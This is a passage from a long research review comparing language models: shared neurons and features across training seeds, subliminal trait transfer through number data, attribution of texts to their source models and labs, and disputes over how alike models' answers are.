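A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed such neurons through training in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more common, especially in the deeper layers, and more than 80 per cent of them were still universal at later stages. Deleting them raised the models' error significantly, so the few neurons shared across seeds are important to the models' performance.

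The other 95 per cent or more of neurons may still compute things that other runs also compute. One run might use a single neuron to detect French text, while another spreads the same signal over five. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in a model's activity that may involve many neurons.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder measures how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder adds the corresponding directions together. Researchers train it to reproduce the activity accurately while using few features at a time.

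### Are the differences only a rotation?

Two runs could have the same features and still look different if their residual streams use different coordinates. Suppose each stream has two numbers, and the next layer of run A detects plural nouns by reading the first one. For some token, A's stream is (3, 1), so the next layer reads 3. Run B's stream is a rotated version of A's, with the values (1, 3) for the same token. B's next layer computes 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, which is also 3, but a researcher who reads only the first number in B gets 1. A rotation can mix the numbers in the stream, which relabelling units does not do, and still leave the model's function unchanged.

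McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that this accounts for most of the difference between seeds. The evidence comes from nine runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, and from a much smaller transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia run and applied it to the others. In the deeper layers it reconstructed their activity worse than a constant guess at the average would. McCann then found the single rotation R that best aligned the activity of two runs, by minimising

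‖A₂R − A₁‖

where each row of A₁ and A₂ holds the two runs' activity on the same token. After this rotation, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variation in the other runs. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations, as one would expect if training has no preferred coordinates for the stream.

Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features match. In the bracket model, the autoencoder also explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in random noise with the same average and correlations as real activity. A high score may therefore show only that the two sets of activity have the same overall shape. Comparing when individual features are active is a harder test. In Pythia, the correlation between runs was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, so the rotation clearly helps but leaves much of the disagreement. In the bracket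 model, McCann also measured how much deleting each of ten components damaged performance. The damage in different runs had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the runs gave nearly the same answers.

The attention heads show more directly that rotation isn't the whole explanation. How strongly a token with stream x attends to an earlier token with stream y depends on a score

xᵀMy

where M is a matrix that belongs to the head. If a rotation R turns x and y into Rx and Ry, and the weights adjust so that M becomes RMRᵀ, the score stays the same because RᵀR is the identity matrix. Two runs that differed only by such a rotation would have identical attention patterns, and every head would have a stability of 1.0. The score of about 0.70 in the middle layers must therefore reflect some other difference. Interchange interventions don't depend on the coordinates either, because they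 copy activity within one model.

The two sets of results are still compatible if runs form similar residual streams but distribute the computation differently among their heads. Centred kernel alignment ignores rotations, so the stable residual streams that Bali and colleagues measured fit McCann's account well. Nobody has yet made both measurements on the same models.

### The autoencoder has a seed too

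A sparse autoencoder also starts from random weights, so some of the differences it finds between language models may come from the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data and changed only the autoencoder's seed. In one experiment, on a layer of Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 possible features, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between seeds. They found this dependence on the seed in three language models, in several layers and with two datasets. It was stronger in TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features, than in an older type that penalises activity.

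Here the language model is the same each time, so none of the disagreement between autoencoders comes from differences between models. If a researcher trained one autoencoder on each of two language models and found that the autoencoders shared 30 per cent of their features, this alone would not show that the models differ. The researcher would first need to know how many features two autoencoders share when both are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down a model's activity but not a complete list of what the model uses.

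The autoencoders may also make runs look more alike than they are. McCann reports that more than 99 per cent of features in Pythia's intermediate layers have a close match in another run, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 between decoder directions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the runs differ by a random rotation. Pythia's residual stream has 512 dimensions, and among 4,096 randomly rotated directions, the closest match to a given direction would usually have a cosine similarity below 0.2. The matches may come from the autoencoders rather than the language models, if the autoencoders started from the same initial weights and many of their directions hardly moved during training.

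### A preference that passes through numbers

Another way to compare the insides of two models is to test whether one can influence the other through unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can happen, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without the instruction. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than before.

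According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model. A simplified model with two weights, p and q, shows why this might be. Suppose that the preference for cats equals p and that the model's choice of numbers depends on

0.6p + 0.8q

Giving the teacher a preference for cats raises p by 1, which raises its number score by 0.6. The student starts with the same weights and is trained to match that score. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to their effect on the score, so p rises by 0.36 and q by 0.48. The student's preference for cats therefore increases, although its training data contained only numbers. In a student from another seed, the number score might depend on q alone. Training would then raise q by 0.6 and leave the preference for cats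 unchanged.

In this example, transfer depends on the angle between the direction that affects numbers and the direction that affects cats. A rotation would turn both directions together and preserve that angle. So if transfer between seeds is weaker than transfer within one seed, models from different seeds must differ by more than a rotation, at least under plain gradient descent.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to bring out a trait. For ten traits, adding the vector made it easier to predict text influenced by the trait, and the improvement was most reliable when the vector and the text came from the same model. Traits that researchers could not bring out by steering, such as a preference for raccoons, also didn't pass to student models.

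Subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* fine-tuned two students on a million number sequences generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one seed, though smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap between the students. Llama may also be less prone to subliminal learning in general, since Nief and colleagues found none in their own tests of Llama 3.1.

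Nief and colleagues also doubt that the effect is a stable property of models. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, the student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as training, but in 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed them. The original rate was 8.9 per cent. Transfer strength is therefore a poor measure of how similar two models are unless the training method and prompts are the same.

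*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on seeds. It compares Pythia models that differ in their initial weights, data order or both. Preferences passed from teacher to student even when the two shared neither. They also passed in both directions between models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, which cannot share initial weights because their layers have different sizes. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities rather than its chosen tokens, those with the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. At least some of the links between unrelated behaviours are therefore common to different Pythia runs.

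## Can frontier language models be told apart by what they write?

The comparisons so far required a network's weights or internal activity, which the developers of most leading language models keep private, but anyone can read the text these models produce. Researchers can therefore train a classifier to identify which model wrote a text, a task called attribution. If the classifier succeeds on texts it wasn't trained on, the models must differ in how they write. Researchers can also alter the texts to find out where the differences lie.

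### Five chat models

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded by newer models. They fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 responses from each of the five to identify which one had written a given text. On another 1,000 responses from each, this classifier was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

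Every model had answered the same prompts, so the classifier couldn't rely on topic. In a version with four smaller models, classifiers trained on responses to one collection of prompts still scored between 88 and 99 per cent on responses to other collections. Classifiers could barely detect changes in sampling settings, which control how a model picks each token from its probabilities. When two sets of responses came from one model with different settings, a classifier told them apart at most 59.6 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50.

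Sun and colleagues did not match the five models by benchmark score, so their result isn't strictly about equally capable networks. But many of the clues they found, such as opening words and the use of bullet points, have little to do with capability.

### Which features give a model away?

Some models write longer answers or use more formatting, but these differences do not fully explain why models can be told apart. Sun and colleagues tested this with post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral v3 7B. A classifier identified the right model for 96.3 per cent of ordinary responses. Accuracy fell only to 93.0 per cent when the prompts asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4 per cent when they asked for plain text without formatting.

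The researchers then altered finished responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier attributed correctly.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four post-trained models | Base models of the same four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Without punctuation and formatting | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
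| Words in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Formatting only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 |

When the words of each response are shuffled, a classifier still identifies the chat model about nine times out of ten, so vocabulary alone is usually enough. Claude used very common words like "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Many of these phrases open a response, which explains why a classifier given only the first token was still right about half the time for both the chat models and the four post-trained models.

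Another model, such as GPT-4o mini, rewrote the responses as paraphrases, translations and summaries. Accuracy stayed above 91 per cent for paraphrases and translations of the chat models' texts, and Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. The figures don't establish this, because classifiers identify the model almost as accurately from shuffled words as from translations. A text apparently contains the identifying information in several forms. A paraphrase also preserves the model's choice of points, their order and their level of detail. A one-paragraph summary loses much of this, and accuracy drops to 58.1 per cent. Because each classifier was trained on texts altered in the same way as those it was tested on, the results also don't show that a classifier trained on ordinary text would recognise a paraphrase.

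Newer models are just as recognisable in at least one narrow setting. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyse political statements under identical instructions. A small classifier learned to identify which model wrote each analysis from analyses of 55 statements, then scored 0.978 on analyses of 24 new ones, where 1 means no errors. GPT-5.2, for example, habitually called claims "not verifiable as stated".

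### Where does the signal arise?

The last two columns of the table compare the same four models with and without post-training. Accuracy was 87.3 per cent for the base models and 96.3 per cent for the post-trained ones. The comparison is rough, because the base models continued passages from the web while the post-trained models answered users' requests. Still, most of what distinguishes the four models seems to be present after pretraining. Post-training clearly adds distinctive formatting, since formatting alone identifies 77.7 per cent of the post-trained models' texts but only 38.5 per cent of the base models'.

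Base models get part of their style from their training data. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish web-text datasets that different developers had filtered differently. When applied to text generated by language models, the classifier could often identify which dataset a model had been trained on.

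But models trained on identical data can also be told apart by their text, as Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*. Model size, training settings and the random seed could each cause the difference. The seed result is the closest of these findings to idiosyncrasy in the sense used here, because runs that differ only in their seed usually score about the same. Perfect predictors of the same text would not differ, so these models must make different prediction errors.

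Some of the seed's influence predates training. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), a transformer with random initial weights already favours certain tokens, and the seed determines which ones. SeedPrints, a method that Yao Tong and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses these preferences to check whether two models grew from the same initial weights. It runs each model on n inputs and averages the outputs:

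ḡ = (1/n) Σ g(xᵢ)

Here g(xᵢ) is the list of scores the model gives every token in its vocabulary after input xᵢ. The method finds the tokens with the highest average scores in each model and tests statistically whether the two models' preferences are related. The paper reports that this signal is detectable at any point in training. Das and colleagues found that well-tuned training removes the effect of the initial weights' scale on accuracy, but a trace of the particular initial weights can evidently remain in a model's preferences. SeedPrints uses the model's scores or its final hidden layer, so it can't identify a seed from text alone.

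### Telling close relatives apart

Models from the same developer usually share much of their data and training methods and are harder to distinguish. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on four sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. It identified the right model 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy on pairs of models ranged from 63.1 per cent for the 14- and 32-billion models to 85.5 per cent for the 14- and 72-billion models. Larger models are generally more capable, so these differences may partly reflect capability.

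*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama models of different sizes and generations. A simple classifier used formatting, grammar, vocabulary and meaning to decide which of two models had written a response, a task where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Pair | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4 |
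| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1 |

In these pairs, a new generation changed the writing more than a nearly ninefold increase in size did. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) had also found early Llama models especially uniform across sizes. Modarres and colleagues had only 799 prompts and used a simpler classifier, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with the Qwen figures. With the same method, they told eight models from different families apart with 81.4 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

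They also fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems and varied how much of the resulting weight change they applied. Applying more of it made the adapted model easier to distinguish from the original, though models at neighbouring steps were often still hard to tell apart. A recognisable style can therefore build up from changes that are each too small to detect.

Attribution is also more accurate when the prompt gives the model more freedom, as one would expect if style shows in the choices left to the model. When Modarres and colleagues tested the eight-family classifier on a new set of prompts, it was right for 95.3 per cent of arguments and pieces of advice and 87.8 per cent of creative texts. Accuracy was only 35.9 per cent when the models rewrote a given text and 39.4 per cent when they combined given sources.

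### Recognising a model by one word

In very open tasks, even one-word answers can help tell models apart if each model is asked often enough. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers such as a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. It used ten tasks in four languages, and most models answered each version 30 times. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

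To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where p and q are the shares of an answer in the two models, m is the average of p and q, and each sum runs over all answers the model gave. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answer in common. For example, if one model always says 47 and another says 47 half the time and 42 the other half, D is about 0.31. The median was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers to a question, and 0.489 between different models.

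These answers also reveal some of a model's ancestry. The model whose answers were most similar to a given model's belonged to the same family 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek base model, was most similar to three DeepSeek models. But a Llama 3.3 derivative from Nvidia was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, and Bruckner suggests that heavy post-training overwrote its inherited preferences.

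Part of the measured difference comes from the companies that run the models rather than from training. The median divergence over all questions was 0.227 when two providers served the same model, compared with 0.463 for different models. Some providers may have used compressed or outdated weights. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before they answer, so the results don't cover many of the strongest models.

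### Naming the lab without a list

All these methods compare a text with samples from known models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They gave a frontier model one text and asked which model had written it, without examples, web access or a list of candidates. In Dietrich's experiment, seeing 40 labelled examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy at choosing among four models from 70.4 to 99.6 per cent.

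The researchers, most of them at the University of Maryland, collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. The models dated from September 2024 to October 2026. Five models then acted as detectors. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each detector named the right lab and, in the last column, the exact model.

| Detector | Lab: texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Lab: texts from the other eight | Lab: all texts | Exact model: all texts |
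|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 59.9 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 49.7 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 44.8 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 22.6 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 |

The near-perfect scores in the first column overstate how well the detectors did, because a detector that answered "OpenAI" every time would get all of OpenAI's texts right. GPT-6.1 Sol came close to doing this, naming OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text. Even Fable 5.2 was right only 51 per cent of the time when it named Anthropic and 39 per cent of the time when it named OpenAI, because it also assigned many of the other labs' texts to these two. But this bias can't explain how the three best detectors separated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from one another almost without error. These detectors also did no better on their own lab's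 texts. Fable 5.2, for instance, recognised 99.3 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, its own lab, and every text from OpenAI and Google.

The writing styles of these three labs' models are still easy to tell apart, although several recent studies find that language models write increasingly alike. The styles also carry over from one release to the next, since Opus 5.5 recognised the lab behind two models released after it.

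Exact versions were much harder to name. Opus 5.5 gave the exact version about half the time for the three oldest models, which came out before mid-2025, but never for any of the 24 models from 2026. Fable 5.2 was right for 64 per cent of texts from the older three and for only one of 1,792 texts from the 2026 models. The detectors usually named an earlier model from the same lab. A detector can hardly name a model that was absent from its training data, so these results don't show that successive versions write alike. The Llama comparisons show that a classifier given examples of two successive versions can distinguish them to some extent.

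### Were some models copying others?

The detectors' mistakes were systematic. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93 per cent of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77 per cent of those by Kimi K2.6 to Moonshot, the Chinese lab that made them, but none of those by the next release, Kimi K3. The three best detectors attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi K3 and by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT.

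One possible cause is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Sun and colleagues showed that this can transfer a style. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then distinguish the two models' responses only 59.8 per cent of the time, down from 96.5 per cent. They also fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier distinguished these copies 98.9 per cent of the time.

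Desai and colleagues point to public reports of distillation that fit the detectors' confusions. Anthropic has reported that Moonshot and Zhipu, among others, distilled Claude. Elon Musk testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and the US government said in an advisory that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5. The fit is imperfect because Anthropic also named Alibaba and MiniMax, but the detectors mostly mistook those companies' recent models for GPT.

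A detector may also name Claude because it doesn't recognise the real author and falls back on a familiar name. This seems to explain many of the mistakes. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed 88 and 93 per cent of texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, but their explanations cited far fewer of Claude's typical traits than they did for Kimi K3. All three detectors noted the same dry wit in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as in Claude, and noted it much less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Desai and colleagues also measured the style of the texts without using the detectors and found the same shifts. It is therefore more likely that Kimi's writing changed between releases than that the detectors merely failed to recognise it, and distillation could plausibly have caused the change. Kimi could also have picked up Claude's style less directly, for example from AI-written text on the web.

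Even a model that learned from another may keep its own style. Modarres and colleagues compared three smaller models with the larger models they were distilled from. Their classifier told each student from its teacher 74.6, 77.9 and 99.6 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on samples of both Kimi K3 and Claude might separate them easily, even though a detector without samples confuses them.

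If Kimi K3 resembles Claude because of distillation, then one lab copied another's arbitrary choices, and the resemblance isn't evidence for the convergence on reality that Huh and colleagues describe.

### Differences in judgement and values

Some traits the detectors cited go beyond style. In their news articles, GPT models tended to point out gaps in the evidence and stay general, whereas Gemini models invented named sources and quotations. Claude models treated opposing views charitably. The detectors' explanations may not reveal how they reached their answers, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave similar descriptions of each lab's models.

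*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) examined values more directly. A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. It may require a model to be both honest and kind, without specifying which matters more when someone wants an opinion on a bad poem about their late father. The researchers generated many such conflicts, tested twelve frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on them, and found that the models often resolved them differently.

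This resembles the underspecification behind the hundred BERT runs, except that here the gap is in a written specification that doesn't rank two conflicting principles. Some disagreements may also be deliberate, because these developers wrote different specifications and trained their models differently, whereas the BERT runs differed only in their seeds. The researchers designed the scenarios to force a choice, so the results don't indicate how often the models would disagree in ordinary conversations.

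## Does being easy to tell apart mean being very different?

A classifier can tell two models apart almost perfectly even if they hardly differ from one word to the next, because it can combine many weak clues across hundreds of words. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the right chat model for 97 per cent of responses, but that accuracy doesn't by itself show that the models write very differently.

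### How weak clues add up

Suppose two models write alike except that each has one favourite word, which makes up 2 per cent of its own tokens and never appears in the other model's text. A single token identifies its author only if it is a favourite word. A classifier shown one token therefore has to guess 98 per cent of the time, and is right 51 per cent of the time overall. In a text of 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words, the chance that no favourite word appears is 0.98²⁵⁶, or 0.6 per cent. The classifier has to guess only in those cases, so its accuracy rises to 99.7 per cent.

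The Bhattacharyya distance measures such differences in general. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two models produce token x, the distance per token is

B = −ln Σ √(p(x) q(x))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For identical models the sum is 1 and B is 0. For models with no tokens in common the sum is 0 and B is infinite. In the favourite-word example the sum is 0.98, so B is 0.02.

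The best possible classifier picks whichever model was more likely to produce the text. If each model wrote half of the texts, this classifier's error is ½ Σ min(p, q), because it is wrong whenever the less likely model was the author. The smaller of two numbers is never greater than the square root of their product, so the error on one token is at most ½ Σ √(pq), which equals ½ exp(−B). If the tokens are independent draws, the sum for a whole text is the one-token sum multiplied by itself once per token. For T tokens, therefore,

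error ≤ ½ exp(−TB)

A similar argument shows that the error is at least ½[1 − √(1 − exp(−2TB))]. Together, the two limits give these ranges for B = 0.02:

| Tokens | Lowest accuracy of the best classifier (per cent) | Highest (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 59.9 |
| 10 | 59.1 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 81.6 | 96.5 |
| 100 | 93.2 | 99.5 |
| 256 | 99.7 | over 99.99 |

The favourite-word models are at the bottom of each range. Two models that choose between the same two words, one in the ratio 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60, also have a B of about 0.02, but a guess based on one token identifies the right model 60 per cent of the time.

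The same reasoning applies to more than two models. If every pair among five models has a B of 0.02, the best classifier identifies which model wrote a 256-token passage at least 98.8 per cent of the time. Accuracy as high as Sun and colleagues found therefore doesn't require large differences at each token.

Real tokens are not independent, because a language model chooses each one based on those before it. The error is still at most half the sum of √(pq) taken over whole texts, but that sum no longer shrinks by the same factor with every token, and it often shrinks more slowly. After "once upon a", both models will almost certainly write "time", so that word doesn't help the classifier. Clues can also be redundant, since a model that has written "1." at the start of a list will soon write "2.". If the first token determined all the rest, 256 tokens would be no more informative than one.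 Dependence can also help the classifier. If two models use "however" equally often, but one puts it at the start of a sentence and the other in the middle, only the order of the words distinguishes them. One therefore can't reliably calculate B from attribution accuracy.

### How far apart are two seeds?

A distance of 0.02 may be smaller than the distance between two runs of the same model. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared models by their KL divergence:

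KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

This is the average log of how many times more probable a model's own output is under that model than under the other. When two distributions are close, it is about four times B. Kishino and colleagues estimated it from the probabilities each model gave to 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text.

Seven runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their seeds were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. If a token averages four bytes, that is 0.28 nats per token, or a B of about 0.07. If tokens were independent, about 75 would then be enough to tell the runs apart with 99.7 per cent accuracy. The conversion is rough, and the distances were measured on passages the models didn't write, but the result fits Suzuki and colleagues' finding that models trained on identical data can be told apart.

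Such a distance need not matter to anyone who uses the models. In another set of models, rounding the weights to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, produced a median divergence of 0.44 bits per byte. That is more than four times the distance between the Pythia seeds, yet users usually treat the rounded copy as the same model.

### Similar answers from different models

Attribution studies look for differences between models, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measures how much their answers have in common. It reports that different language models give strikingly similar answers even when a prompt has many good ones. The researchers selected 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4, such as "Write a metaphor involving time." To check that the requests were open-ended, they showed each of 100 examples to three people, and a majority agreed for 89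 of them.

The researchers gave the prompts to more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered every prompt 50 times, with sampling settings that allow considerable randomness. The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then computed the cosine similarity between these lists.

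The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Answers from a single model were even more alike, averaging above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some overlaps were word for word. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". For the metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues report that the answers from all 25 models formed just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

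This is all consistent with accurate attribution. Embedding similarity is high when two answers say much the same thing, but a classifier can identify the model from a small difference that recurs. Answers from the two models with favourite words would be almost as similar between models as within each model, yet their longer texts would be easy to attribute.

### How similar is similar?

The evidence for the hivemind is disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also re-examined answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models.

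They found no sign of two clusters of ideas. Of the original answers, 90.2 per cent compared time to a river and only 3.3 per cent to weaving, which was less common than the thief metaphor. Of the new answers, 80.5 per cent used the river and 13.6 per cent the weaver, which was less common than either the sculptor or the pickpocket. Some answers contained several metaphors. Clustering methods usually found at least four groups in both collections, though very coarse settings could still produce two. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but correcting it makes the agreement on one metaphor look stronger.

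The answers about time were also unusually uniform. When a language model sorted the answers by main idea, the most common idea accounted for 68 per cent of the answers about time, but only 23 or 24 per cent of those about silence, food, hope, beauty or nature.

The same answers show how models can share an idea and still be recognisable. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered a choice of several metaphors in 86 per cent of its answers about time, whereas none of the five OpenAI models did. A classifier could use this habit to tell them apart even if Gemini always included the comparison of time to a river.

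Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline, for which Jiang and colleagues paired answers to unrelated prompts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a passage about doubling the oxygen in the air. These pairs have a median similarity of about 0.11. Any two people answering the same prompt would also score far above that if they stayed on topic, so the comparison can't show that models are unusually alike.

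A stricter baseline compares answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. When Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label the ideas, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20 per cent scored above 0.8. When they used clusters of embeddings instead, the figures were 0.72 and 32 per cent. In the original experiment, 61.2 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8 under one sampling method, two to three times the baseline share. Some excess similarity therefore remains under the stricter baseline.

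The remaining effect is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they copy or resemble one another, because the 61.2 per cent refers to pairs of answers from the same model. Average similarity between different models ranges from 0.71, about the level for answers with different ideas, to 0.82, roughly 0.1 higher. This suggests that some pairs of models share ideas more often than others, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of prompts.

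Schaeffer and colleagues' measurements can also be used to separate variation within models from variation between them. For metaphors about time, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.85, while the pooled figures imply an average of about 0.69 for answers from different models. Across the twelve topics they tested, differences between models account for between 36 and 52 per cent of the total spread in the answers. That share would be close to zero if every model drew its answers from the same distribution. The models therefore differ systematically, even on a measure that mainly reflects meaning.

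Another result from Jiang and colleagues points the same way. For each prompt, the 50 most similar answers from the 25 models came from about eight models on average. They read this as evidence of homogeneity, since all 50 would come from one model if the models were completely separate. But if a model's identity made no difference, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, although the most similar answers are not a random draw and a few very repetitive models could lower the count.

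### What remains unsettled

Neither paper measures how varied people's answers to the same prompts would be, so we don't know whether the models are less varied than the people whose writing they learned from. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, for example, so a model that often does so may only be reproducing a common human choice. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts, but discarded the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

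The similarity scores are also an imperfect measure of shared ideas. A pair of answers with the same idea scores higher than a pair with different ideas only about 73 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may miss some creative variation. They also leave open whether the resemblance between models comes from shared pretraining data, similar post-training or training on other models' outputs.

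Some of the sameness depends on the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five other ways, such as telling the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The answers became more varied by most of their measures, and the most common idea became less dominant among the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and rewording the prompt had less effect on how far apart the models' typical answers were. They did not test whether the more varied answers were good.

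### What attribution can show about training

Being able to tell different labs' language models apart is weak evidence that chance in training makes networks differ, because the models also differ in their data, their post-training and the character their developers intended. A deliberately chosen tone is still an idiosyncrasy, but it doesn't show that repeating the same training would produce a different network. Sun and colleagues' classifier was much less accurate at telling two base models apart after both had been trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, so the choice of post-training data can account for a large part of what it detects.

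The distances that Kishino and colleagues measured support this caution. Randomly paired models of different types, such as Llama and Mistral, had a median divergence of 2.2 bits per byte, compared with 0.95 for pairs of the same type and about 0.1 for the Pythia seeds. The larger distances can't be attributed to the labs' choices alone, because the models also differed in capability and size, and Pythia models of different sizes were between 0.15 and 1.7 bits per byte apart. But a seed effect as large as Pythia's would make up only a small part of the distance between two labs' models.

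Attribution accuracy is also a poor guide to whether models are becoming more different over time, because it depends on the classifier. Desai and colleagues' five detectors differed widely in accuracy on the same texts. Accuracy may rise from one year to the next because researchers have built better classifiers, trained them on more examples or given them longer texts. With B fixed at 0.02, lengthening the texts from 50 to 256 tokens raises the guaranteed accuracy of the best classifier from 82 to 99.7 per cent.

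Accuracy can also stay high while models converge. If the two models with favourite words used them half as often, accuracy on 256 tokens would fall only from 99.7 to 96.2 per cent. The length of text a classifier needs to reach a given accuracy would show the change more clearly, because halving B roughly doubles that length when the tokens are independent. A fair comparison between generations of models would also need the same prompts, number of training examples and type of classifier, with the classifier retrained for each generation.

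## Do more capable models give the same answers and make the same mistakes?

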